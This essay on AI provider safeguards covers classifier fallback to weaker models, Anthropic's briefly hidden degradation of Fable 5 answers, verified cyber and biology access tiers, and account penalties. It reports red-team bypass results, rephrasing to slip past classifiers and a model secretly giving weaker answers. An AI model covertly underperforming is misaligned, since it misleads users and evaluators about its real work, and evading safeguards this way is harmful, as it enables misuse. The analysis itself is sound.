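Anthropic and OpenAI have published a lot about how well their classifiers work and how often they interrupt users. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions had at least one fallback. Since misuse is rare, most affected users probably had legitimate purposes.

Skilled attackers have tested how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Anthropic reports that outside testers found no universal bypass of Fable's classifiers in more than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing. The UK government's AI Security Institute got answers to single harmful cyber questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got Fable to carry out several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. The institute described these results as interim and warned against using them to compare safeguards.

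Neither company has published evidence that fallback reduces misuse. The available figures don't show how many flagged users rephrased their request, moved to another service or gave up, or whether anyone carried out a less damaging attack because a weaker model had answered.

Fallback could make misusers more or less likely to try again. A misuser who gets a usable answer from Opus has less reason to retry on Fable than one who gets a refusal. But the notice also shows that a classifier has acted, and Anthropic advises users on its help page that editing the message before retrying often helps. This is reasonable advice for someone with a harmless question, but misusers can follow it too.

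Anthropic could measure the effect on attempts without weakening its protection. Users can already choose whether a flagged request switches models or pauses the conversation. For moderately risky requests, the company could assign these two responses at random and count how many people in each group try again. It keeps all traffic on Fable for 30 days to study attacks, so it should have the records it needs.

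### When the weaker model catches up

Fallback depends on the weaker model being safe enough to answer, and developers have to reassess that as models improve. Anthropic gave Opus 5 about the same biology safeguards as Opus 4.8, because it judged Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 followed within a few months and was more capable, so Anthropic gave it classifiers like Fable's and made Opus 5 its fallback.

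Anthropic has been more cautious in cybersecurity. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training, yet flagged cyber requests on Opus 5 still go to Opus 4.8. This fallback works only while Anthropic keeps Opus 4.8 running. OpenAI has since retired GPT-5.2 from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, a thread on its forum.

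If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger fallback, misusers could get more help even if the classifier stayed the same. A model that produced working exploits in half of the Firefox trials would raise r from 0.10 to 0.57.

By Anthropic's reasoning, a stronger fallback can still be acceptable if other companies' models have improved as much, because someone misusing Claude gains nothing extra from it. Its draft scale for rating bypasses measures capability against the tools available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A bypass would have been severe if it let a model discover the flaw before anyone else could. It would now score zero, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

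This is a reasonable way to judge what one company adds. If a flaw is easy to find with any model, blocking Claude from finding it hurts defenders and barely slows attackers. But each company can truthfully say that its new model adds little to what its rivals already offer, while the help available to attackers keeps growing. Defenders get better tools too, but a small hospital may still take months to install the fixes.

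Anthropic's rule for prohibited requests avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what other models can do. For dual-use requests, the company could set a fixed limit on how capable a fallback model may be at the most dangerous tasks, and keep that limit even after rivals' models exceed it. Some misusers would then switch to those models, as would some security researchers who need the same abilities for their work.

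## Should users be told that a safeguard has acted?

When Claude passes a flagged request to a weaker model, the user sees a notice. For about a day in June 2026, one of Fable 5's safeguards instead weakened the model's answers without showing a notice. A notice helps an honest user correct a mistake, but it also lets someone attempting misuse learn what the classifier catches.

### The hidden limits on Fable 5

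Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. On page 13, it disclosed that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as requests to build the systems that train them or design AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well, and unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, the limits would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since removed the original wording, but Willison (2026) quotes it.

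Anthropic said it could change the text the model received, shift the model's internal activations as it wrote, or add a small set of extra trained weights. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It gave no figure in the disclosure for how much worse the answers would be. In its revised system card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

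Anthropic worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most likely to ignore that ban. A spokesperson later added that, for national security reasons, Anthropic did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The limits also protected Anthropic's commercial lead.

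AI researchers objected within hours, and Sharon Goldman (2026) collected their reactions for Fortune in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the limits would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Both objections apply equally to limits that users can see.

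Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objected to the secrecy itself. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI" and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier and a visible downgrade, as it did for biology. Anthropic's own constitution supports his objection, since it directs Claude to be open when it declines to help and not to pass off a deliberately weaker answer as its best.

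On Wednesday 10 June, Anthropic gave in and said that flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would receive a reason. In the statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." It did not withdraw its technical reason for secrecy. In a longer version of the statement, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it expected the visible safeguard to produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

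### The argument for secrecy

Anthropic's case for hiding the limits runs roughly as follows:

1. A visible safeguard tells a misuser every time it acts.
2. A misuser can use that feedback to learn which requests get through.
3. To withstand this, a visible safeguard must be sturdier, which takes longer to build and means flagging more honest requests.
4. A hidden safeguard gives much less feedback, so the provider can aim it narrowly and launch sooner.
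5. A hidden safeguard can therefore give the same protection while affecting fewer honest users.

The claims about feedback are sound. In earlier experiments on platforms, people reworded posts just enough to pass an automatic check, and a persistent misuser has more reason to do so. It also seems that Anthropic could launch the hidden version sooner and target it more narrowly.

The argument for secrecy is weaker when the misuser is a large AI company. A company that trains models measures its results constantly, and might notice that Claude's suggestions kept making them worse. Competitors also had reason to watch for this, because the system card had disclosed it. Secrecy would still slow such a company down, because poor results are a much less reliable sign of a safeguard than a notice is. But it would probably work better against people with fewer resources, who were not Anthropic's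 main concern.

### The argument for telling users

The opposing case starts from what an honest user does with the answer:

1. Users treat an answer as the model's real attempt unless something tells them otherwise.
2. Any classifier will flag some honest requests.
3. A user who doesn't know that a safeguard has acted can't rephrase the request, use another model, discount the answer or appeal.
4. Users whose requests were never flagged can't rule it out either, so they start to doubt good answers.
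5. A hidden safeguard can therefore do more harm to honest users than a visible one that flags many more of them.

A bad answer is weak evidence that a safeguard has acted, because models also make ordinary mistakes. Suppose the hidden limit doubles the chance of a bad answer. A typical user who gets one should raise their estimate that the limit was active from 0.03% to only about 0.06%. Someone who trains language models professionally might start at 30% and should then move to 46%, but they still wouldn't know whether to distrust Claude or their own experiment.

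Understanding AI reports that critics also worried about researchers who test models. A researcher measuring how well Fable could speed up AI development might have recorded a low score because of the hidden limits and concluded that the model was less dangerous than it was. The system card discusses the risk that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. With hidden limits in place, a company that noticed strange failures couldn't easily tell whether Anthropic's policy or a misaligned model had caused them.

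In the cost model, f is the ratio of an honest user's loss from an intervention to their loss from a refusal. Secretly weakening an answer can push f above 1, because an engineer who builds on a bad answer may lose more than one who gets no answer and looks elsewhere. But secrecy also lets the provider flag fewer people, so the comparison depends on how many users each approach affects.

The blogger thezvi argues that the doubt matters most. Visible downgrades in 0.3% of cases would be better, on this view, than hidden ones in 0.03% if users worried about 3% of their queries. Some invented costs show how little doubt this requires. Assume that both versions prevent the same amount of misuse, that nearly all flagged requests are honest, and that a refusal costs an honest user 1 unit:

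| Per million requests | Hidden limit | Visible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests | 300 | 3,000 |
| Loss for each flagged request | 2 | 0.3 |
| Total loss from flags | 600 | 900 |
| Requests whose answers users doubt | 30,000 | 0 |

If users didn't doubt their answers, the hidden limit would be better, even though each flagged user loses far more. The two policies do equal harm if each doubted answer loses the user 0.01 units, a hundredth of the loss from a refusal. A user could easily lose more than that by running one extra check on a piece of code. The result would change if hardly anyone worried, but Anthropic had announced the policy to everyone while refusing to say when it applied, which was likely to make people worry.

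A provider can tell users that a safeguard acted and name the general topic without revealing which words triggered the classifier or how close the request was to its threshold. Fable's visible fallback works much like this. Anthropic also told users how to report a mistake, by giving the fallback a thumbs-down in the app or filing an appeal form for API requests. This kind of notice still lets misusers know they were caught, but it also tells honest users that the answer came from a different model, which is what they most need to know.

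### Unannounced switching in ChatGPT and Codex

OpenAI had already faced two similar complaints. When it began moving sensitive ChatGPT conversations to another model in September 2025, paying users complained that they weren't getting the model they had chosen. Nield explains in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the switching off and often couldn't tell when it happened. One user called the model menu "basically UI theater".

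OpenAI replied that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. This was weak notice because users have to suspect a switch before they think of asking, a point The Decoder also made. By October, the desktop site had a small icon that showed the model's name when a user hovered over it, according to a user in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The user said that the mobile app showed nothing, and claimed to have screenshots of switches on messages that weren't sensitive.

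The concern that disclosure helps users probe the safeguard is much weaker for conversations about distress, since few people in a crisis are trying to defeat it. Some users who were attached to the older GPT-4o might have learned to avoid sensitive words, but that seems a minor drawback. A better reason for limiting disclosure is that a prominent label could make someone feel that the chatbot had handed them off just as they opened up. Discreet wording would mostly solve this problem.

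The Codex user who complained of rerouting in February 2026 had to turn on technical logs to confirm it, according to *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) had announced new cybersecurity safeguards and a scheme for trusted users. As with Fable, the company had published a general policy, but the user couldn't tell from it why the tool had changed that day.

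The notices OpenAI then promised would link to identity verification, according to the reply quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. Developers using the API would instead get an error code, which is more disruptive than a silent switch but shows that a safeguard has acted. On its current help page for these checks, OpenAI tells users that a notice doesn't by itself mean they have broken a rule.

### Do explanations reduce later violations?

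The best-known evidence on whether explaining a decision changes what people do next comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators can remove a post with or without an explanation. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed a sample of 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. This is encouraging for AI providers, who could not write millions of explanations by hand.

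The moderators did not choose at random which removals to explain. They may have given explanations more often to people who seemed willing to learn, and those people might have improved anyway. The researchers used statistical controls, but these can only account for differences that appear in the data. A fall in removals can also mean that people have learned to get past the filter.

In a separate survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had just been removed, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) found that 37% didn't understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. A later study of two large communities, *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024), found that users who had seen explanations given to others went on to post more than similar users who hadn't seen any. Posting more is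 good for a forum, but it isn't evidence that the bystanders broke fewer rules.

For AI assistants, these studies mainly support the idea that notice helps people who want to comply. A biology teacher who learns that a question resembled weapons research can add context or accept the weaker model's answer. Someone planning a weapon already knows the rule. The Reddit studies can't show how much such a person would gain from an explanation, since few of their users had a comparable reason to persist.

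### Reducing reach without telling the user

Social media companies have also tried the opposite approach, often called shadow banning. The platform leaves a user's posts up but hides them from search results, replies or other people's feeds, and the user sees nothing unusual. The aim is to deny users feedback, as with Fable's hidden limits. A spammer who doesn't know about the restriction has no reason to open a new account.

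Reddit once used shadow bans on ordinary rule-breakers as well as spammers. In 2015, it introduced account suspensions that users could see, describing them as a transparent alternative, and kept shadow bans mainly for spam. This division seems sensible because an automated spam account has no legitimate work to lose, while a person who has broken a rule may be able to change or may have been punished by mistake.

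Outsiders find it hard to tell even whether shadow banning has happened. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2021), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, examined more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles for signs of limited visibility. Twitter had denied shadow banning and sometimes blamed such limits on bugs. The restricted accounts clustered among people who interacted with one another, so the researchers concluded that random bugs were a statistically unlikely explanation. They couldn't observe whether the restrictions reduced abuse, because that would require the platform's own records.

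There is better evidence that secrecy makes users suspicious. In a survey for *Shedding Light on Shadowbanning* (2022), Gabriel Nicholas of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, found that nearly one in ten US social media users believed a platform had shadow banned them in the past year. Many of them may have been wrong, because a post can get little attention simply because it is uninteresting, but they had no way to check. Critics expected hidden limits to create the same kind of suspicion among Claude users.

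### The duty to give reasons in EU law

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act restricts this kind of secrecy. Since February 2024, a hosting service (one that stores information at a user's request) has had to give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it imposes certain restrictions because it considers the user's content illegal or contrary to its terms. These restrictions are removing or demoting content, stopping payments, and suspending the account or all or part of the service.

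The provider must state what it has restricted and for how long, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or term it applied, and how the user can challenge the decision. It must do so by the time the restriction takes effect, if it has the user's contact details. The law exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which is similar to the distinction Reddit made for spam. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court found that X had breached Article 17 by restricting a Dutch user's reach without properly explaining the restriction.

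EU legislators adopted the act in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, and it fits AI assistants awkwardly:

| Action | Does Article 17 apply? |
|---|---|
| X hides a user's post containing an image made with Grok | Yes, because X hosts the post |
| An AI company removes a custom chatbot that a user had published in its public store | Very likely, because the company hosts and displays what the user supplied |
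| An AI company suspends an account used only for private chats | Disputed; it depends on whether storing the chats makes the service a host |
| An assistant gives a weaker answer to one private request | Doubtful |

The last case is doubtful because Article 17 mainly covers information the user provides, while the safeguard changes the model's reply. A lawyer could argue that the user's prompt is stored information, that Anthropic considered it contrary to its terms, and that a deliberately weakened answer suspends part of the service. If a court accepted all three points, hidden limits like Fable's would be unlawful in the EU, though Anthropic could probably still keep the classifier's exact threshold secret.

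## Does verifying users allow safer access?

The wording of a request doesn't always show what the sender intends. Verified access therefore relies on evidence about the sender and loosens safeguards for people who can provide it. OpenAI gave the ambiguity of requests as its reason for starting a verification scheme for security work in February 2026. For example, someone who asks for flaws in a program is much more likely to be patching it than planning a break-in if they can show that they work for the company that wrote it.

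### How verification changes the odds

In the cost model, verification changes p, the probability of misuse, before a classifier runs. Suppose a flagged request has a 1% chance of being misuse, and 20% of the honest people who send such requests get verified but only 1% of the misusers do. For a verified sender, p falls to about 0.05%. With H at 100, allowing was the best response when p was below about 0.37%, so the provider should answer verified users in full.

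For everyone else, p rises only to about 1.2%. Most honest people never apply, so being unverified is very weak evidence against anyone.

The next table compares four policies for that flagged request. It uses the same middle option as before (r = 0.2, f = 0.3) and leaves out the cost of the checks.

| Policy | Expected loss, H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle option for everyone | 0.50 | 2.30 | 2,000 |
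| Full answer if verified, otherwise middle option | 0.45 | 2.32 | 2,080 |
| Block everyone | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Full answer if verified, otherwise block | 0.80 | 0.89 | 101 |

Adding verified access to either policy always adds some harm, because a few misusers pass the check. Verified access can reduce misuse only indirectly, by making stricter safeguards for everyone else easier to justify. With H at 1,000, replacing the middle option with a block for all unverified users would cut the expected harm from 2.0 to 0.1 and also reduce the total loss.

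When H is one million, the same check lets through far too many misusers, so blocking everyone is best. Verification would be better only if fewer than about one in 50,000 misusers passed the check.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic used to offer verified security professionals a single level of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October 2026, describes three tiers, which cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models:

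| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default cap | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
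| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant does this work professionally. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and show a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile. These rules should make it hard to qualify with a hastily invented security firm, though a patient group could still establish a real firm to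 gain access.

Applicants for Specialized Access have to explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review each application together.

A volunteer who maintains the mail server from the earlier example could apply for Defense Access and get help confirming a reported flaw. Exploit development requires Red Team Access, which isn't open to individuals, so the volunteer might have to stop before writing the full attack.

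Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything the user says is for a malicious purpose. Anthropic's biology safeguards also stay in place.

Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data to look for misuse, unless their organisation already has an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A firm needs separate approval to serve clients, and those clients may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Otherwise, an approved firm could extend its looser safeguards to customers nobody had checked.

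### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now part of Daybreak, its range of security products. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was giving vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers a more permissive model, after some partners complained that earlier models refused dual-use questions. By June, OpenAI offered three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards, and a specialised model called GPT-5.5-Cyber.

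In August, OpenAI reorganised the verified levels into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the safeguards on some general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

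| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference in this test. It removes checks that run outside the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still leads it to refuse these requests. OpenAI had to train a different model to serve verified users who are hired to attack systems. The test covers few of the defensive tasks Blue is meant for, so it doesn't show that Blue is useless.

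The 2.0% figure also doesn't rule out that a malicious user could do harm with a Blue account. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on a standard test of turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. The model evidently has the skill, but whether it uses it seems to depend on the setting in which it receives the request.

OpenAI has been more cautious with its newest models. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, it keeps standard cyber safeguards for Blue users and loosens them only for Red users. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so a verified freelancer using GPT-6.2 Astra gets the same cyber safeguards as an unverified user. By contrast, Anthropic's Defense Access accepts individuals and includes Mythos 5.2.

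Approved Daybreak users must also turn on the looser safeguards, which are off by default in the Codex app. This limits the number of requests that run with fewer checks. OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase the risk from misaligned models as well as from misuse. Verifying a user's identity can't prevent an honest tester's agent from attacking the wrong system. To guard against that, OpenAI recommends isolated environments and automatic review of risky actions.

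### Smaller programmes for biology

Biologists' professional work still triggered Fable's fallback in August 2026, and they have had a narrower route to access. Anthropic was setting up an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*.

Anthropic says its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The programme was invitation-only in September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs.

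OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI says it considers safety and governance, including an institution's biosafety and security controls, before granting access. It also acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

The cost model gives a reason to treat biology more strictly. A check that admits one misuser in a hundred may be good enough for many cybersecurity tasks, but not for help with a weapon that could kill millions. An institution can supply protections that a photo ID can't, such as controlled laboratories and colleagues who might notice something wrong. But limiting access to institutions excludes honest biologists without such an employer, and an institution can still employ a misuser.

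### Delays, blocks and lost access

Published information covers these programmes' rules much better than their results. Anthropic's help page, for example, gives target review times but not the number of applications approved or refused. Anthropic acknowledges there that high demand has pushed Red Team reviews past their two-week target. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

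Verified users still encounter false positives. Anthropic warns them that its models and classifiers may still block permitted security work. OpenAI tells approved users that its systems may block, slow or reroute some of their requests, and that the model may refuse. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across the leading models. The verification programmes were supposed to solve this problem, and OpenAI's first one had been running for six months by then.

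Verified users can also lose access through no fault of their own. In August 2026, OpenAI withdrew Blue access from some individual users after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. OpenAI confirmed this on a help page, writing, "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption." It didn't say how many people were affected or what had gone wrong. The wording suggests that the process had approved accounts it shouldn't have. If so, some users may have had looser safeguards without a proper check.

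OpenAI emailed affected users who needed to verify again and invited them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access. At the time, people who failed verification generally couldn't retry or appeal. OpenAI has since begun offering some of them another attempt, though its support staff still can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it.

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user describes losing access in July only because their account was no longer on an eligible paid plan. When they tried to verify again, the page got stuck. OpenAI's email had told them to contact Support about errors, but Support replied that the matter was outside its control. This is one person's report, but it fits OpenAI's description of what Support can do.

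None of this evidence measures misuse. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asserts that identity checks and existing safeguards together "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm" but won't prevent all misuse. OpenAI could test this claim by comparing confirmed cases of misuse among verified and unverified users, but differences in detection could skew the results. Verified users are blocked less often, so their misuse might leave fewer traces, while closer monitoring might uncover more of it.

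The benefit to honest users would be easier to measure than the effect on misuse. When qualified applicants are waiting for access, a provider could choose at random whom to admit first, then compare how much authorised work is finished by those admitted and those still waiting. Nobody would lose access they already had. Misuse would probably be too rare to show up in such a trial.

### Who gets left out

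The upper tiers suit large organisations. A freelance tester can't get Red Team Access as an individual. A one-person company couldn't employ two certified testers, so it would need another qualification, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which a big security vendor can demonstrate more easily than a volunteer.

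Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told Axios in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The companies' main answer to this problem is to accept individual applications for the lower tiers. This concession helps independent researchers, but how much depends on which models and tasks those tiers include. OpenAI's answer has weakened as it has released stronger models without extending Blue to them.

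Nationality and location can exclude people too. Daybreak isn't available in every region. Governments' influence over access became much more direct in June 2026, when the US barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. OpenAI called this a temporary step and objected to making it the long-term default.

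Nationality is poor evidence about an individual. If a rule shuts out every foreign security researcher to stop a handful of spies, almost all the people it affects will be honest, and the spies may have other tools. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University who also works for an AI security company, made a similar objection to the order against Anthropic, telling reporters that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's findings and saw no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

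The US government is involved in reviewing applications for Specialized Access. A French grid operator that wanted to test its own defences would have to accept a foreign government's involvement, and might reasonably decide to use another model.

### Privacy and the companies' power

Verification requires honest users to give up privacy before they've done anything suspicious. Besides submitting an identity document, security researchers may have to let the provider store prompts that describe unpatched flaws in their employers' systems. Those records help the provider find misuse but would also be valuable to a thief.

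Some organisations can reduce this risk. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, and OpenAI allows projects with zero data retention to use GPT-6 Cyber if they set up a separate safety-processing system. These arrangements do little for individual researchers, who have to trust the provider or go without access.

The companies also decide who is trustworthy. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI sells its own security products while deciding which outside firms may use its most permissive models. It also bars Daybreak users from building the access into products for customers, for which it has a partner programme. OpenAI has a good safety reason to control resale, but the same rule could protect it from competitors. An independent appeal body and published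 approval rates by country and type of applicant would help hold the companies accountable for these decisions.

### Impostors, stolen accounts and insiders

Looser safeguards make a verified account more valuable to steal. OpenAI reports using GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could give an attacker greater control. Someone using a defender's stolen account could exploit such flaws instead of reporting them.

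Both companies have therefore tied access to account security. OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is present when they sign in. A stolen password is useless without the key. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026, then moved it to 1 October. But honest users may permanently lose their accounts if they lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys.

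Anthropic makes organisations with Defense Access replace their API keys, the codes that let software use Claude, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December, the company will stop accepting long-lived keys in this tier and require a form of sign-in that resists phishing. For Red Team Access, it already requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and the cap of 75 users leaves fewer accounts to steal.

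These rules work best against outsiders. A security key can't stop its rightful owner from misusing the account or letting someone else use it, and a background check finds only past misconduct that left a record. Monitoring still matters after approval, because someone can pass every check honestly and misuse their access later.

Verification should at least make a ban harder to escape. A banned user can open another account with a new email address, but can't easily get a second passport or a new firm with a year of history. If the provider keeps a record of the users it has banned, verified users have more to lose by breaking the rules.

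## Do warnings, strikes and suspensions change what account holders do?

Most people who use an AI assistant never prove who they are, but a provider can still judge an account by its history. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all use some form of account ladder, a series of increasingly severe penalties that may run from a warning through a suspension to a ban. These penalties are meant to change what the account holder does later, whereas blocking a request stops only that request.

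### Why penalise the account?

Several flags on one account can be strong evidence of misuse, even though a single flag is weak evidence. In the earlier example, where misuse was 1 case in 10,000 and the classifier was right 99% of the time, one flag meant only about a 1% chance of misuse. A second flag in a row on the same account raises the chance to about 50%, and a third raises it to 99%.

That calculation treats an honest user's flags as independent, which they often aren't. If one honest user in 1,000 is a virologist or security tester whose work triggers the classifier half the time, the chance that an account with three flags belongs to a misuser drops from 99% to less than half. A provider that automatically banned accounts at the third flag would ban more honest specialists than misusers. A warning at that point lets the specialist explain.

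A warning about the account also makes the account holder more likely to believe that the company will detect misuse. Someone who gets five refusals may assume that the system keeps no record of them, but a notice that refers to past conduct shows that the company has connected them.

The drawback of escalating penalties is that they give misusers time to continue. If a provider bans an account at the third violation it detects, and it detects one violation in ten, a misuser commits 30 violations on average before the ban. Banning at the seventh detected violation raises that average to 70, and the count restarts if the misuser opens a new account.

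### The ladders at Google and OpenAI

Google's penalties for Gemini API developers escalate from an email to temporary limits, suspension and finally closure, which can extend to the developer's other Google services. Google also notifies users of its consumer AI products when it confirms a violation, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions on their whole Google account. Someone who keeps years of email and photographs in that account has far more to lose than access to a chatbot, which should make the threat more effective but also makes a mistaken penalty much worse.

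OpenAI may send a warning that leaves the account working, suspend the account temporarily, or close it permanently. Grounds for a warning include harmful content, spam and attempts to get around safeguards. Some warnings set a deadline for fixing the problem. OpenAI lets users ask for a review at every stage, including the warning, which is more than Google promises Gemini API developers. Neither company commits to going through every step, so users can't count on a warning before a ban.

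OpenAI has a separate temporary penalty for suspicious cybersecurity activity through its API. For example, a company whose coding tool runs on an OpenAI model might have 5,000 customers, one of whom tries to write malware. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if the company attaches a unique identifier to each customer's requests, OpenAI may cut off only the suspected customer, after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation, and the other 4,999 customers would lose the tool too. The restriction lasts seven days unless support staff lift it sooner.

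This gives developers a strong reason to send identifiers, but the identifiers are only as reliable as the developer's sign-up process. If the suspected customer can register for the coding tool again under another name, they will look like a new person to OpenAI.

### Warning Twitter users about suspension

In *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues at New York University tested whether the threat of suspension alone changes behaviour. They collected tweets containing hateful terms in July 2020 and watched 5,754 recently created accounts that had posted some of them. Twitter suspended 59 of these accounts within two weeks. The researchers had already saved lists of the accounts' followers. Among the followers of 27 suspended accounts, they found 4,327 who used hateful terms in at least 3% of their own tweets.

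They randomly assigned these followers to receive one of six warnings or none. Each warning was a public tweet telling the follower that someone they followed had lost their account, probably for hateful language, and that the same could happen to them.

In the following week, the share of warned users' tweets that contained hateful terms fell by 0.7 percentage points, or roughly a tenth, from an average of about 7%. The researchers found no lasting effect over four weeks.

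A tenth is a fairly large effect for one tweet from a stranger with about 100 followers. An official warning might work better, since Twitter could carry out the threat, but it might also provoke a backlash that the polite tweets from strangers did not. The researchers counted words from a fixed list, so a user who switched to coded insults would have seemed to improve.

The results only partly fit deterrence theory. The warnings that stressed losing an account seemed to work least, and neither version of them had a statistically significant effect alone. They should have worked well if people had changed their behaviour because they feared that loss. Yildirim and colleagues suggest that the warnings may simply have made people think about their language, but the differences between the six versions were too small to settle the question.

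Hateful users also had some reason to doubt that they would be suspended. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a 2026 study of Twitter accounts, found that posting scams or adult content strongly predicted suspension, while posting hate speech predicted it less strongly. A warning is less credible when people can see others break the same rule and keep their accounts. Users of AI assistants can't see one another's conversations or bans, so they have to judge the risk mostly from what happens to them.

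### Facebook comments near the deletion threshold

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied real penalties using 412 million comments that American adults posted on Facebook between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Above one threshold, Facebook hid the comment from people who used the default view. Above a higher threshold, it deleted the comment and warned the commenter. Commenters who had recently broken the rules once also lost the right to post for a day.

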